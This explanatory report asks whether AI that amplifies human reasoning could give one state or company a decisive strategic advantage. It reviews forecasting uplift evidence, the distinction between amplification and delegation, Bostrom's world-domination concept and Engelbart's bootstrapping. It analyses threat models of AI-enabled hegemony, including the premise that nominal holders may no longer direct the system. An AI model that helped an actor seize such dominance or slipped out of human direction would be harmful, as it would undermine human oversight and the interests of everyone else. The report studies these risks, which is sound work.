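# Whether AI That Strengthens Human Reasoning Would Give Its Holders a Decisive Advantage

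## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people forecast events, carry out research, make plans and argue a case. People can also use this help to build better AI systems, which can then help them more. If one company or government went through this cycle ahead of everyone else, it might gain an advantage that no rival could overcome. Whether it would depends partly on the technology, but also on how much power clever plans can bring and whether the people nominally in charge of such a system would actually control it.

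Reasoning is used broadly here to include sensing what is going on, understanding it, planning what to do and acting on the plan. People do it together as well as alone, for example in a weather service or a cabinet. This usage follows Oliver Sourbut, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, whose podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute ranges from collective fact-checking and scenario planning to coordination between groups. Epistemic tools are software that helps people find out what is true and decide what to do, and their promoters mostly think of them as protection. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a twelve-week programme in 2025 for people building such tools, was based on the hope that the tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk", meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. If the tools are even close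 to that powerful, it matters who has them first.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope that machines might increase human intelligence, as engines had increased human strength, is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956), a British pioneer of cybernetics, compared the thinkers of his day to Roman engineers, who could wish for stronger slaves but had no steam engine. He noted that a modern workman commands a thousand horsepower but supplies only about a tenth of one himself, and that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and argued that selection can happen in two stages, so that a small choice leads to a larger one. For example, a man choosing between the two plumbers he knows makes a choice of one bit, and his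 secretary then picks the plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Licklider (1960), an American psychologist turned computer scientist, kept people much closer to the work in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between and found flaws in the reasoning. He expected this arrangement to last only until machines outdid the brain at most things, but did not say whether that would take 10 years or 500.

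In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the idea to superhuman intelligence, which he predicted within thirty years. He listed several routes to it, including a computer becoming conscious and what he called intelligence amplification, through better links between people and machines. He thought amplification was very likely the easier of these two, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in human beings. Even in 1993, he reckoned, a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He didn't think anyone would stop, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, but by the end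 of the paper he could no longer say that it was. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", which is more or less the worry at issue here.

Much of what Licklider assigned to the machine is now routine. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose AI models search and summarise technical literature, write and run programs, analyse data, draft plans and forecasts, and argue either side of a question in ordinary language. When run as agents, meaning that they use software tools over many steps, the strongest models can work for hours on engineering and research problems. They also do work he assigned to people, such as proposing hypotheses, working out proofs and assessing arguments. They still make confident mistakes, and a person often still has to step in during a long task. The interim he described has clearly begun, but people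 disagree about how much of it remains.

### Amplification, delegation and full automation

Amplification is AI help that makes a person or group reason better while they still form the judgement themselves. In delegation, the AI makes the judgement and the person approves the result or merely receives it. In full automation, the AI's output leads to action without any person in between. These categories can be hard to apply because the same software can be used in all three ways. One workable test is whether the person could tell if the output were wrong.

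A chess player can use an engine, a program that searches for strong moves, to amplify her own reasoning. She studies a position, settles on a sacrifice, and then runs the engine, which finds the reply that refutes it. She works through the refutation until she sees why the sacrifice fails, and she keeps some of the benefit when the computer is off. If she instead copies the engine's first choice into her next game without understanding it, she has delegated the decision. When two engines play each other, there is no human player whose reasoning they could help.

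Vinge wanted tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to find out whether a person working with a strong program could play better than the program alone. The answer probably depends on how strong the program is. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, mentions a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by an older engine, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer one. The older engine was rated about 3050 and the newer one 3290. Under the standard rating formula, the newer engine should score about 3.2 points out of 4 against the older one alone, so the result is roughly what one would expect if Naroditsky had added nothing, though four games are far too few to settle it. At that level, a player who only wants to win has a fairly good reason to stop relying on her own judgment.

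Suppose an AI system gives a government minister a plan for rationing electricity in an emergency, with thousands of interlocking steps. She has the authority to approve it, knows what she wants from it and can read the summary, but neither she nor her staff could find an error in it in the time they have. If she signs it, the decision is legally hers, but by the definitions above she has delegated the judgement.

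Ashby's original amplifier is itself a machine of this sort. He imagined users who name the conditions they want in a society (fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, more than £500 a year for every family) and a machine that finds a form of organisation that meets them. The users choose only the goal. Such delegation can be sensible. Ministers have always signed things they cannot check, and Ashby points out that company directors who appoint a personnel manager are selecting the selector. But a minister can question a civil servant, ask another for a second opinion, dismiss them both, and rely on some knowledge of what civil servants generally want. Whether she is directing anything when she uses an AI system depends on how much of this she can also do with the system. Vinge complained that the decision-support software of his time was too "oracular", and he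 wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them. If the minister could alter an assumption, watch the plan change and understand why, she would have moved some way back towards amplification.

A research team that asks an AI system to criticise its own drafts is close to what Licklider had in mind. The system lists objections, and the team checks each one against the data and rejects the bad ones. Checking an objection usually takes less skill than thinking of it, so the researchers can still make the judgements even where the system finds faults better than they do. If an objection turns on mathematics that nobody in the team can follow, however, they are in the minister's position for that paragraph. The likelier problem seems to be that the team gradually stops checking. After finding nine objections sound, a team with a deadline will tend to accept the tenth unchecked.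 The system can also influence the work without making any of the decisions in it, because a tool that changes what is feasible changes which questions people take up. Licklider was embarrassed to find how much clerical feasibility, rather than intellectual ability, governed what he chose to attempt.

### What would make an advantage decisive

A holder is the person, organisation or state that can both direct an AI system and deny its use to others. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has users but no holder. A company that rents out its model remains a holder as long as it can cut off its customers. KatjaGrace distinguishes the group that builds a system from the group that controls it. She also points out that an AI system could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if its copies worked for many different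 parties. She notes that technologies usually turn out this way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He means a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its possessor to achieve "complete world domination". An ordinary competitive edge is far smaller. A trading firm with better forecasts earns more than its rivals, but they keep trading, hire away its staff and copy its methods. Dominance in one field is normally not enough either. The owner of the world's best drug-discovery system still depends on regulators, courts and suppliers.

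A possible exception is a field that governs the others. One participant in the discussion of KatjaGrace's notes argued that a project need not outproduce the world economy if it could control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting piece to the notes, replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. If a firm came to dominate the economy, he thought governments were more likely to seize its assets than the firm was to seize the world's resources. But he conceded that an AI might do well in a conflict the world was entirely unprepared for.

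A temporary lead counts only if its holder can use it to achieve something that outlasts it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and readers of KatjaGrace's notes disagreed about whether that was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that an attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs to follow quickly, could have given the United States control of the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. The disagreement can't be settled by experiment, but it shows that an advantage might be decisive even if its holder never uses it, and that a holder might not know whether it has one. A third reader remarked that a government facing even odds of hegemony and destruction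 would probably not gamble. Bostrom likewise separates the question of whether a project has the advantage from whether it would go on to form a singleton, his word for a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of coordination.

The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A score on a test of AI capability therefore cannot establish a decisive advantage by itself, because rivals may have improved by as much. The entry also distinguishes dominating the world from being able to destroy it. Domination may be much harder, because the holder might need to be safe from every existing and future attack.

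Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes dominating an opponent from merely being much more powerful. The United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and on his account it failed in all three to get the political outcome it fought for. His extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have very simple technology but have kept outsiders, often by force, from settling among them or ruling them. The island seems a weak example, since no state has much to gain there or has tried very hard, and Mateusz grants that such factors matter. But it does show that he is asking for more than Bostrom. In the most ambitious version that Mateusz considers, the winner imposes its values on other countries, makes them last, and keeps the harm it does within morally acceptable limits.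 Bostrom's definition sets no limit on harm, so a holder that did not care how many people died would need a smaller advantage to meet it than a scrupulous one would.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting AI-assisted reasoning to bring a decisive strategic advantage needs five premises:

1. AI greatly improves its users' reasoning.
2. The gains feed further gains.
3. Better reasoning brings power.
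4. Rivals cannot soon obtain the same.
5. The people said to hold the system direct it.

If all five assumptions hold, the gains are large enough, and the lead lasts long enough, the holder pulls away from its rivals until they can no longer resist it. This conclusion depends on every one of the five assumptions.

If AI help improved reasoning only slightly, having sole use of it would give only a slight advantage. The relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI help than without it. Experimenters have measured uplift in several settings.

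Suppose instead that the uplift was large but did not lead to further gains. Using improved reasoning or tools to make the next improvement is called bootstrapping, and Douglas Engelbart built a laboratory around the idea in the 1960s. Without it, the holder would have a single improvement and a fixed lead over its rivals. Christiano argues in KatjaGrace's notes that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology outweighs the difference in size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a gain of something like 10,000-fold. Its work would then be equivalent to ten trillion dollars' worth, which is still a modest fraction of what the world produces. He considers a single jump of this kind conceivable but unlikely. So without bootstrapping, "greatly improves" would have to mean an enormous gain for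 the holder's advantage to be decisive.

If better reasoning did not bring power, the holder would be like a brilliant adviser whom nobody has to obey. Carrying out a good plan still takes money and equipment, and usually the cooperation of people with their own plans. Some plans also depend on experiments that nobody can speed up.

If rivals could soon buy, copy or rebuild the system, everyone would reason better and no one would dominate. Christiano thinks this is what normally happens, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group with an invention usually sells or leases it. Vinge argues that a ban only lets somebody else get there first. If so, rivals are never far behind, which makes a race more likely but a lasting lead less likely. He also observed that in the modern world the losers adopt the winners' methods.

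If the people said to hold the system did not direct it, a decisive advantage might exist without belonging to them. A minister who signs what she cannot check is a small-scale example. Her government may beat every rival while she has less and less influence over how it does so.

Even if the argument fails, a state could in principle come to dominate the world by means that have nothing to do with reasoning tools. Nor would the argument's failure rule out lesser advantages. Mateusz describes two that would matter a great deal to a country's neighbours: one country would eventually win any war, though with sizeable losses, and another negotiates from a privileged position but still has to compromise.

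The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. For illustration, someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 0.33. At 0.95 each, the figure is about 0.77. Evidence for one premise can also count against another. Handing more of the judgement to the system may speed up the cycle of improvement, since people are slow, but it weakens the claim that people are directing it. Selling access pays for the next system but also lets rivals use the present one. The sections below test each premise in turn, beginning with how much AI help improves human reasoning.

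## How much AI improves human reasoning

A person working with an AI system can do better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone. So AI could greatly improve its users' reasoning even if the users contributed almost nothing. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't won't show whether the users contributed much, because it doesn't measure how well the AI does by itself.

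### Uplift and synergy

Alongside uplift, it helps to measure synergy, which is how much better people and AI do together than the better of the two does alone. If H is the human's score, A is the AI's and T is the score of the two as a team, then

uplift = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Suppose an analyst working alone answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the AI alone gets 80 right, and the analyst gets 75 right when she can consult the AI. Her uplift is 15, the improvement over her own score, and the synergy is minus 5, because she still scores 5 below the AI. She would have gained 20 by copying the AI's answers.

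An analyst working with an AI can score lower than the AI would alone. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the AI gets 80 right and the analyst gets 60, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then both are right on 48 questions, only the AI is right on 32, only the analyst is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. The AI is right in nearly three-quarters of their 44 disagreements. If the analyst sides with it in three-quarters of them, but can't tell which of them is right on a given question, she gets the 48 they agree on, 24 of the 32 and 3 of the 12, for a total of 75. To beat 80, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules the AI. If she could always tell who was right, she would reach 92.

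So synergy depends on knowing when the other party is wrong, which is a different skill from answering the questions. This also gets harder as the AI improves. With an AI that scores 95, the two disagree on 41 questions, and the analyst is right on only three of them. That number would be even lower if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as people and systems that read the same sources probably do.

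Uplift matters most to the holder of a system. A government whose score on a task rises from 60 to 75 with AI help has improved, whether or not the AI could have scored 80 alone. But if it could, a rival that lets the AI decide gets the 80. When synergy is negative in this way, people working with the AI do worse than the AI alone, so anyone under competitive pressure has a reason to delegate the decision to it.

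Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turned this distinction into a metric. Their Cognitive Amplification Index is the synergy divided by the better of the two solo scores, so the analyst's team gets −5/80, or about −0.06. They illustrate it with an engineer diagnosing a fault from sensor readings. The engineer alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI alone 80 per cent and the two together 92 per cent, which gives an index of 0.15. They also define a dependency ratio, the AI's solo score divided by the team's score, and treat values between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. The engineer's team has a ratio of 0.87.

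The ratio seems less useful than the index. Whenever the AI is better than the human, the ratio is just 1 divided by (1 + the index), so it adds no information about who did the thinking. Any team that improves on such an AI by less than a quarter counts as AI-dominated, even if the human caught every error the AI made. A further metric, the change over time in the human's unaided score, does add information because it would detect a loss of skill.

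Di Santi and Florida tested their metrics on a thousand simulated agents with six skills each, not on people. Some agents gave every task to the AI, some gave it none, and some started out giving it half. In one typical configuration, the index was 0 for full delegation, −0.03 for the mixed group and −0.27 for the agents that used the least AI. No group scored above zero in any of the baseline runs, even when the simulated skills never decayed. This is mostly because each agent either hands over a task or does it alone, so its skill cannot improve the AI's answer. The index became positive only when Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill contribute to the assisted answer. They say the simulation is not evidence about real people, and experiments would be needed to find out whether human skill contributes in a similar way.

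### Forecasting against managers and investors

Forecasting is a good source of evidence because the outcomes eventually become known and no model can have memorised them beforehand. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a tournament in which forecasters predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that don't exist yet. The projects were still raising money and had launched after the training data of every model in the test ended. Each forecaster saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which covered the product, the team and the risks but left out the money raised so far. All the forecasts were made within 72 hours in late October and early November 2025, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes.

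Nineteen large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The human participants were 346 managers recruited online, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with business-school training, who ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without any technology. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy and excluded managers who seemed to be using AI.

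The main score was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the real one, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and OpenAI's leading GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The best model ordered 79 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the best investor and 56 per cent for the managers.

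Thirty projects is a small sample. The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but the gap between the best model and the best investor might be (p = 0.063), especially since that model was the best of nineteen. A fluke is less likely, though, because GPT-5 models came close behind it, and the leading models again did well when Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test, without the humans, on 26 further projects. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom, although they were among the leaders on most standard tests.

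The result also depends on the measure used. Investors care mostly about finding the few projects that raise a lot, and the managers did this better than all three investors. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50 per cent for the investor with the best overall ranking. But the largest project alone raised about two-fifths of the top five's total, so this measure depends on one or two good calls.

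Nobody in the tournament worked with an AI, so it measures H and A but not T. Csaszar and colleagues later estimated T by averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's. The combined ranking scored 0.67, an uplift of 0.22 over the investor and a synergy of −0.07. Averaging is a crude substitute for teamwork, because the investor never saw the model's reasons and so could not object to them or be persuaded by them. Csaszar and colleagues accept that people who worked with the model during the task might have done better than the averaged ranking.

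### Forecasting against the professionals

Managers recruited online are not a very high bar. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, keeps a group of professional forecasters chosen for their track records, and it has repeatedly matched a team of ten of them against the ten best bots in a separate qualifying round. In this contest a bot is a program that researches a question and submits a forecast without human help, usually with one or more language models inside it. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that the professionals gave it. Zero is a draw. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the history:

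| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, on geometric average across questions. A score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1 per cent less. The bots were not visibly catching up for four seasons, then closed most of the gap in the next. Metaculus (2026) projected in February 2026, near the start of that last season, that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027.

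In the spring, the professionals still did better than the bots by some measures. They outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, according to a fuller copy of the analysis by Metaculus (2026), but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every bot when Metaculus ranked them all as individuals. However, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, whereas the bots had an hour and a half.

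AI has also been compared with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on its own continuously updated test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, where AI has less of an advantage than on questions such as the next value of an economic statistic. A serious weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares today's systems with them by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for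 autumn 2026.

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. A year earlier, Metaculus's own entry, a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had come 37th.

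The placings are an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the Cup gives most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours forecasters who answer every question early and keep updating. The bot that came 37th had 551 competitors, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results, points out that only 51 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot also ranked 37th among those 51, so it could have beaten hundreds of people mostly by answering more questions. Participation can't explain how AIs beat the most diligent humans in 2026, though, and answering every question is itself useful to an organisation that wants forecasts.

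Developers also point to their profits on prediction markets, where people bet on events. One of the founders of the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to the Hindustan Times. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports another founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. These stories are weaker evidence than the tournaments. People whose bots lost money rarely give interviews, and a fast trader can profit from stale prices without forecasting better than anyone else. Nobody could repeat a 55,000-fold return with a large sum, because the bets would move the market. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Cup, reports a more ordinary 6 per cent gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

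In these contests, the best AI forecasters are roughly as accurate as the best people. An organisation that already employed superforecasters would gain little accuracy by switching to AI, but would save a lot of money and time. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a ministry could estimate the probability of every assumption in all its plans and update the estimates every morning. Being able to forecast this much may be the largest improvement AI offers, though per-question scores don't measure it.

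### Predicting and deciding

Most of these questions ask what will happen, usually within a few months. Someone making a decision wants to know what will happen *if* she does one thing or another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts in those conversations expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

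Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. If the minister with the rationing plan asks how likely fuel shortages are if the government announces rationing, the correct answer is "very likely", because governments announce rationing when shortages are coming. That doesn't mean her announcement would cause a shortage. She needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen if she made the announcement with what would happen if she didn't, and only one of those outcomes can ever be observed.

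AI forecasts over longer horizons are also mostly untested, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead.

### People working with AI

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports an early trial in which about a thousand people consulted a chatbot while answering six forecasting questions. Those with an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. People whose assistant had been instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such things normally happen) did about as well. If bad advice helps about as much as good advice, some of the benefit must come from something other than the quality of the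 advice, perhaps from having relevant facts available or spending longer on the question. This looks like a real improvement, but the trial didn't establish whether the people added anything to what the AI could have done alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, so uplift was positive and synergy was negative. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, while the combination tended to gain in tasks where they had to create something, such as a piece of text. Teams also gained where the human alone beat the AI and lost where the AI alone beat the human.

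The analyst's disagreements with the AI may explain that pattern. A person who is better than the AI at a task probably also has a fair idea of when to ignore it, while a person who is worse will often overrule it when it is right. Most of the experiments predate today's models, and AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks, so synergy in decisions has probably become harder to find.

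The newer evidence is limited but mostly fits. Csaszar and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026 on people using AI for strategic judgement. In one, Kanis and colleagues found that AI use could substantially change how broadly and deeply people thought about a problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. This is odd if AI alone can out-predict managers, because users could have copied its answer. They may take considerations from the AI but reach their own conclusions, and so collect more reasons without weighing them any better. In the other, Camuffo and colleagues found that whether people examined the AI's output critically or passively went along with it depended on whether they had a structured copilot or a general chatbot.

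Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which the AI is already well ahead on a clearly defined task and a human who makes the final decision tends to reintroduce errors. Weak team members in general cause this problem, including weak AIs. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams larger than ten did worse as weaker bots joined. Similarly, two of the strongest models in the Kickstarter tournament scored 0.77 together, slightly above either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes. A human superforecaster working with an AI might still meet both conditions, but most managers probably wouldn't meet the first.

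People who forecast with AI for a living seem to think that their own work contributes to the forecasts. Riviere treats his company's AI like another professional whose view he takes into account. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The agent also has faults that a supervisor can catch: it can't open some web pages, occasionally misapplies probability, and is sometimes overconfident or misses connections. He believes the open question is how much human supervision these systems still need. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither reports how the AI scores with and without a supervisor.

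Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the "human" scores in open contests are scores for people working with AI. If an AI beats people who were using AI, the result may be weaker evidence about unaided human judgement than about whether a person should still have the final say. As fewer experts work without AI, unaided human performance will become hard to measure.

### A null result in the laboratory

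AI help does not always improve people's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the second, a difference of roughly one person.

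So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Even so, it is a useful corrective to results from written tests. Even a model that can explain the protocol perfectly can help only with the problems a novice describes to it, so she has to notice that the cells look wrong before she can ask why. She also has to carry out the answer herself.

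The novices in the comparison group had the internet, so the trial measured how much language models add to a search engine. If they had worked from memory, the models would presumably have looked far more useful. Similarly, a holder's advantage over a rival is the difference between what the holder has and the best thing the rival can get.

### Why strategy is hard to measure

A state or company that hoped to dominate others would need good strategy more than anything the experiments above have measured. *Strategy* here means choosing actions to bring about a desired future, usually while others are trying to bring about a different one. Csaszar and colleagues' tournament, which they call a test of strategic foresight, tested one part of strategy, ranking uncertain ventures. But the projects didn't react to the forecasts, the outcome was known within weeks, and everyone agreed on what counted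 as success.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic reasoning into four levels, building on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". At the first and lowest level, the strategist asks what will happen if present trends continue. At the second, she asks what will happen if she takes a familiar action; at the third, what would happen if she tried something nobody in her position has done; and at the fourth, what new way of seeing the problem would make a desired result possible. In the essay's example of the step from the first level to the second, the delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with discount coupons buy more and conclude that it should hand out coupons freely, even though coupons change the behaviour of only a particular group. Its example of the third level is Apple,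 which had succeeded in designing its own chips for phones and reasoned that the same approach would work for laptops.

Nearly all the forecasting results belong to the lowest level, and the difficulties with conditional questions begin at the second. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest, because organisations hand over decisions when they can verify results. If so, the published evidence will remain strongest for the kinds of reasoning that matter least to a would-be hegemon. AI may still be good at the other kinds, but people on both sides of the argument will be relying on impressions to judge that.

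The effect of AI advice on major government decisions is hard to measure, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose the advice raised the share of a cabinet's major decisions that turn out well from 60 to 70 per cent, which would be a large improvement. By the usual sample-size formula, a researcher would need about 350 decisions made with the advice and 350 made without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A cabinet that makes ten such decisions a year would take about 70 years to make that many.

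Feedback is also slow. The Kickstarter tournament tested models from 2025, and newer ones had overtaken them within a year. Nobody will be able to judge a defence plan or a company's move into a new industry for five or ten years, so by the time a trial of strategic advice has results, the AI it tested will be long obsolete.

Strategic questions also lack an agreed right answer. If a war goes badly, the strategy may have been wrong, or it may have been the best available and failed through bad luck, and its planners and critics often disagree about what it was meant to achieve. Some researchers try to get round this by testing whether AI agrees with experts. Csaszar and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.52 between language models' assessments of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists, but they point out that the models and the investors might share the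 same biases. Other researchers use business simulations, in which language models have beaten human players. But the designer sets the payoffs in a simulation, so a player can win by working out the rules of an artificial world.

An easier approach is to find an ordinary test whose scores correlate with strategic skill. Csaszar and colleagues tried three benchmarks, one at a time, across the nineteen Kickstarter models. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was significantly related to forecasting accuracy, and it accounted for about a third of the variation. That is suggestive, but exam results seem a very weak basis for trusting a model with foreign policy.

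Some scholars doubt that better measurement would strengthen the case for AI. They argue that the best strategies start from a new theory of how some part of the world works, and that a system trained on what people have already written can only recombine it. Csaszar and colleagues concede that Kickstarter barely tests this claim. The argument that AI can never produce new theories seems weaker now that AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs. But a new theory of how to win a trade war mostly can't be checked the way a proof can, so the people deciding whether to act on it might struggle to tell a brilliant theory from a plausible bad one.

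### What AI improves, and what people add

The evidence is strongest that AI improves short-range forecasts from public information. A user who would otherwise rely on ordinary managers gets much more accurate forecasts, while one who already has superforecasters mainly gets forecasts faster, at a lower price and on more questions. AI also helps people produce written work and speeds up research before a judgement. Hong and colleagues found no reliable gain from mid-2025 models for novices doing practical laboratory work. Nobody has measured well whether AI improves strategy, and it would be a mistake to infer an answer from forecasting scores, however high they become.

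A person who answers the same question from the same information as a stronger AI usually adds little and may well make the combined answer worse. She can add more when she knows something the AI doesn't, as an ambassador might after dinner with the finance minister. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and what to do about the answers. These contributions may be very valuable, but the experiments leave them out because a fair comparison gives everyone the same question and the same summary.

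The first premise therefore holds for some kinds of reasoning and remains unproven for others. The 0.8 used earlier for illustration seems too low for the claim that AI gives most organisations much better short-range forecasts and, on present evidence, too high for the claim that it greatly improves their strategy. Where the gain is best established, it comes mostly from the AI's own judgement, so a holder who wants all of it will often have to accept that judgement without revising it, which this report counts as delegating.

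## Using better reasoning tools to build better ones

A one-time improvement gives its holder a fixed lead. To keep widening that lead, the holder has to use each improvement to make the next one larger or quicker. Douglas Engelbart tried to do this with computers in the 1960s, and his attempt is still the most useful historical test of the second premise.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart, an American engineer, published his plan in 1962 in *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework*. He argued that what a person can work out depends on her language, tools, methods and training together, so changing one alters what she can do with the others. To demonstrate this, he made writing harder by having someone use a pencil tied to a brick, and asked how civilisation would have turned out if people had never had anything easier to write with. He expected computers to have the opposite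 effect. For example, a writer who could rearrange her text instantly could start from loose notes and find the structure as she went along, which few people would attempt on a typewriter.

Engelbart also had a theory of how such tools would improve, which the Doug Engelbart Institute explains in *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*. He divided an organisation's work into three levels. Activity A is the organisation's ordinary work, activity B improves how people do A, and activity C improves how people do B. In a hospital, A is treating patients. B might be introducing a better system for patient records, and C might be finding a better way to choose and test such systems, so that the next one takes six months to introduce instead of three years. In a company that sells AI, A is serving customers, B is building the next model, and C is building the tools used to build models. A gain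 at level C could be worth the most, because it applies to every later improvement.

Bootstrapping, a term Engelbart coined, links the levels. The Doug Engelbart Institute points out that a team improving software for working together can bootstrap, whereas a team improving cattle ranching can't, because better ranching doesn't make anybody better at improving ranches. The Institute expects the software team's gains to build up like compound interest. Engelbart ran his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in California on this principle. Its staff were the first users of the system they were building, and wrote their programs and reports on it.

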